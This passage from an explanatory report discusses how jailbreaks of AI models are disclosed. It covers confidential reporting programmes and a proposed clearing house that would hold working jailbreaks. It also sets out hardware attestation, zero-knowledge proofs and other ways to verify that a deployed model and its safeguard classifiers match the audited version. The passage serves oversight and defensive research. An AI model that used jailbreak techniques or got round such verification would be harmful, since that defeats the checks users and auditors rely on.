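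Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that full prompts and harmful answers should stay confidential. They want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, and to warn governments and other affected developers before then. This resembles traditional practice in software security, where researchers typically wait a few months before publishing.

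Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 already works much like this. It offers no payment, but anyone can report a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like similar programmes for weapons jailbreaks.

In the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would grade reports by a common standard, notify every affected developer and publish how long fixes take. They base the idea on CERT/CC, which has coordinated the reporting of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released a tool called FLARE-AI that sends AI vulnerability reports to CERT/CC, but developers can choose not to take part. A clearing house would also need very good security because it would hold working jailbreaks.

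### Proving which system is running

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that red-teaming can expose a model's weaknesses but can't verify, through prompts alone, that users are getting the expected version. Researchers are working on technical proofs that would let a developer show which version is running without handing over the model.

One approach uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that even the operating system can't read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains the basic mechanism, called remote attestation. Applied to an AI model, it would work like this:

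1. During the test, the hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model or the code that runs it.
2. When the model is in use, the hardware on the developer's servers computes the hash again and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
3. A user or auditor checks the signature and compares the two hashes. If they match, the same model and code are running.

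*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the safety test itself in such an environment. The auditor wouldn't need to see the model, nor the developer the test questions. The hardware would sign the results for a public registry, where users could check that they were talking to the audited model. This could suit government tests that use secret questions about weapons.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a research meeting that FAR.AI co-hosted in May, describes this approach and three others:

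| Method | How it works | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environments | The hardware signs a fingerprint of the model and code | Users must trust the chipmaker; physical attacks are hard to stop; typically impractical for the largest models |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A mathematical proof shows that a particular computation produced the answer, without revealing the model | Historically many orders of magnitude slower than running the model, though the gap is closing |
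| Recomputation | Someone runs logged requests again and compares the answers | The same model can give slightly different answers to the same request; a prototype addresses this |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar signals indicate what the chips are doing | The picture is noisy and coarse |

None of these is ready for routine use on the largest models. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that it would take one to four years to develop a way to prove that a deployed model is the one that was evaluated. It was unclear whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon were selling protected environments for general computing by September 2026, but neither offered this kind of proof to customers using AI models through their main platforms, Vertex AI and Bedrock.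 Anthropic has promised a prototype that would tie a model's answers to a specific version.

A fingerprint of the model alone wouldn't show whether a block rate applies to a given system, because it couldn't distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which differ only in their safeguards. The fingerprint would also have to cover the classifiers, their thresholds and the code that sends each request through them. It would then change whenever the developer retrained a classifier, so users would know that the old test result no longer applied, but not whether the new classifier was better or worse. It still couldn't cover the people who review suspicious accounts and decide whom to ban.
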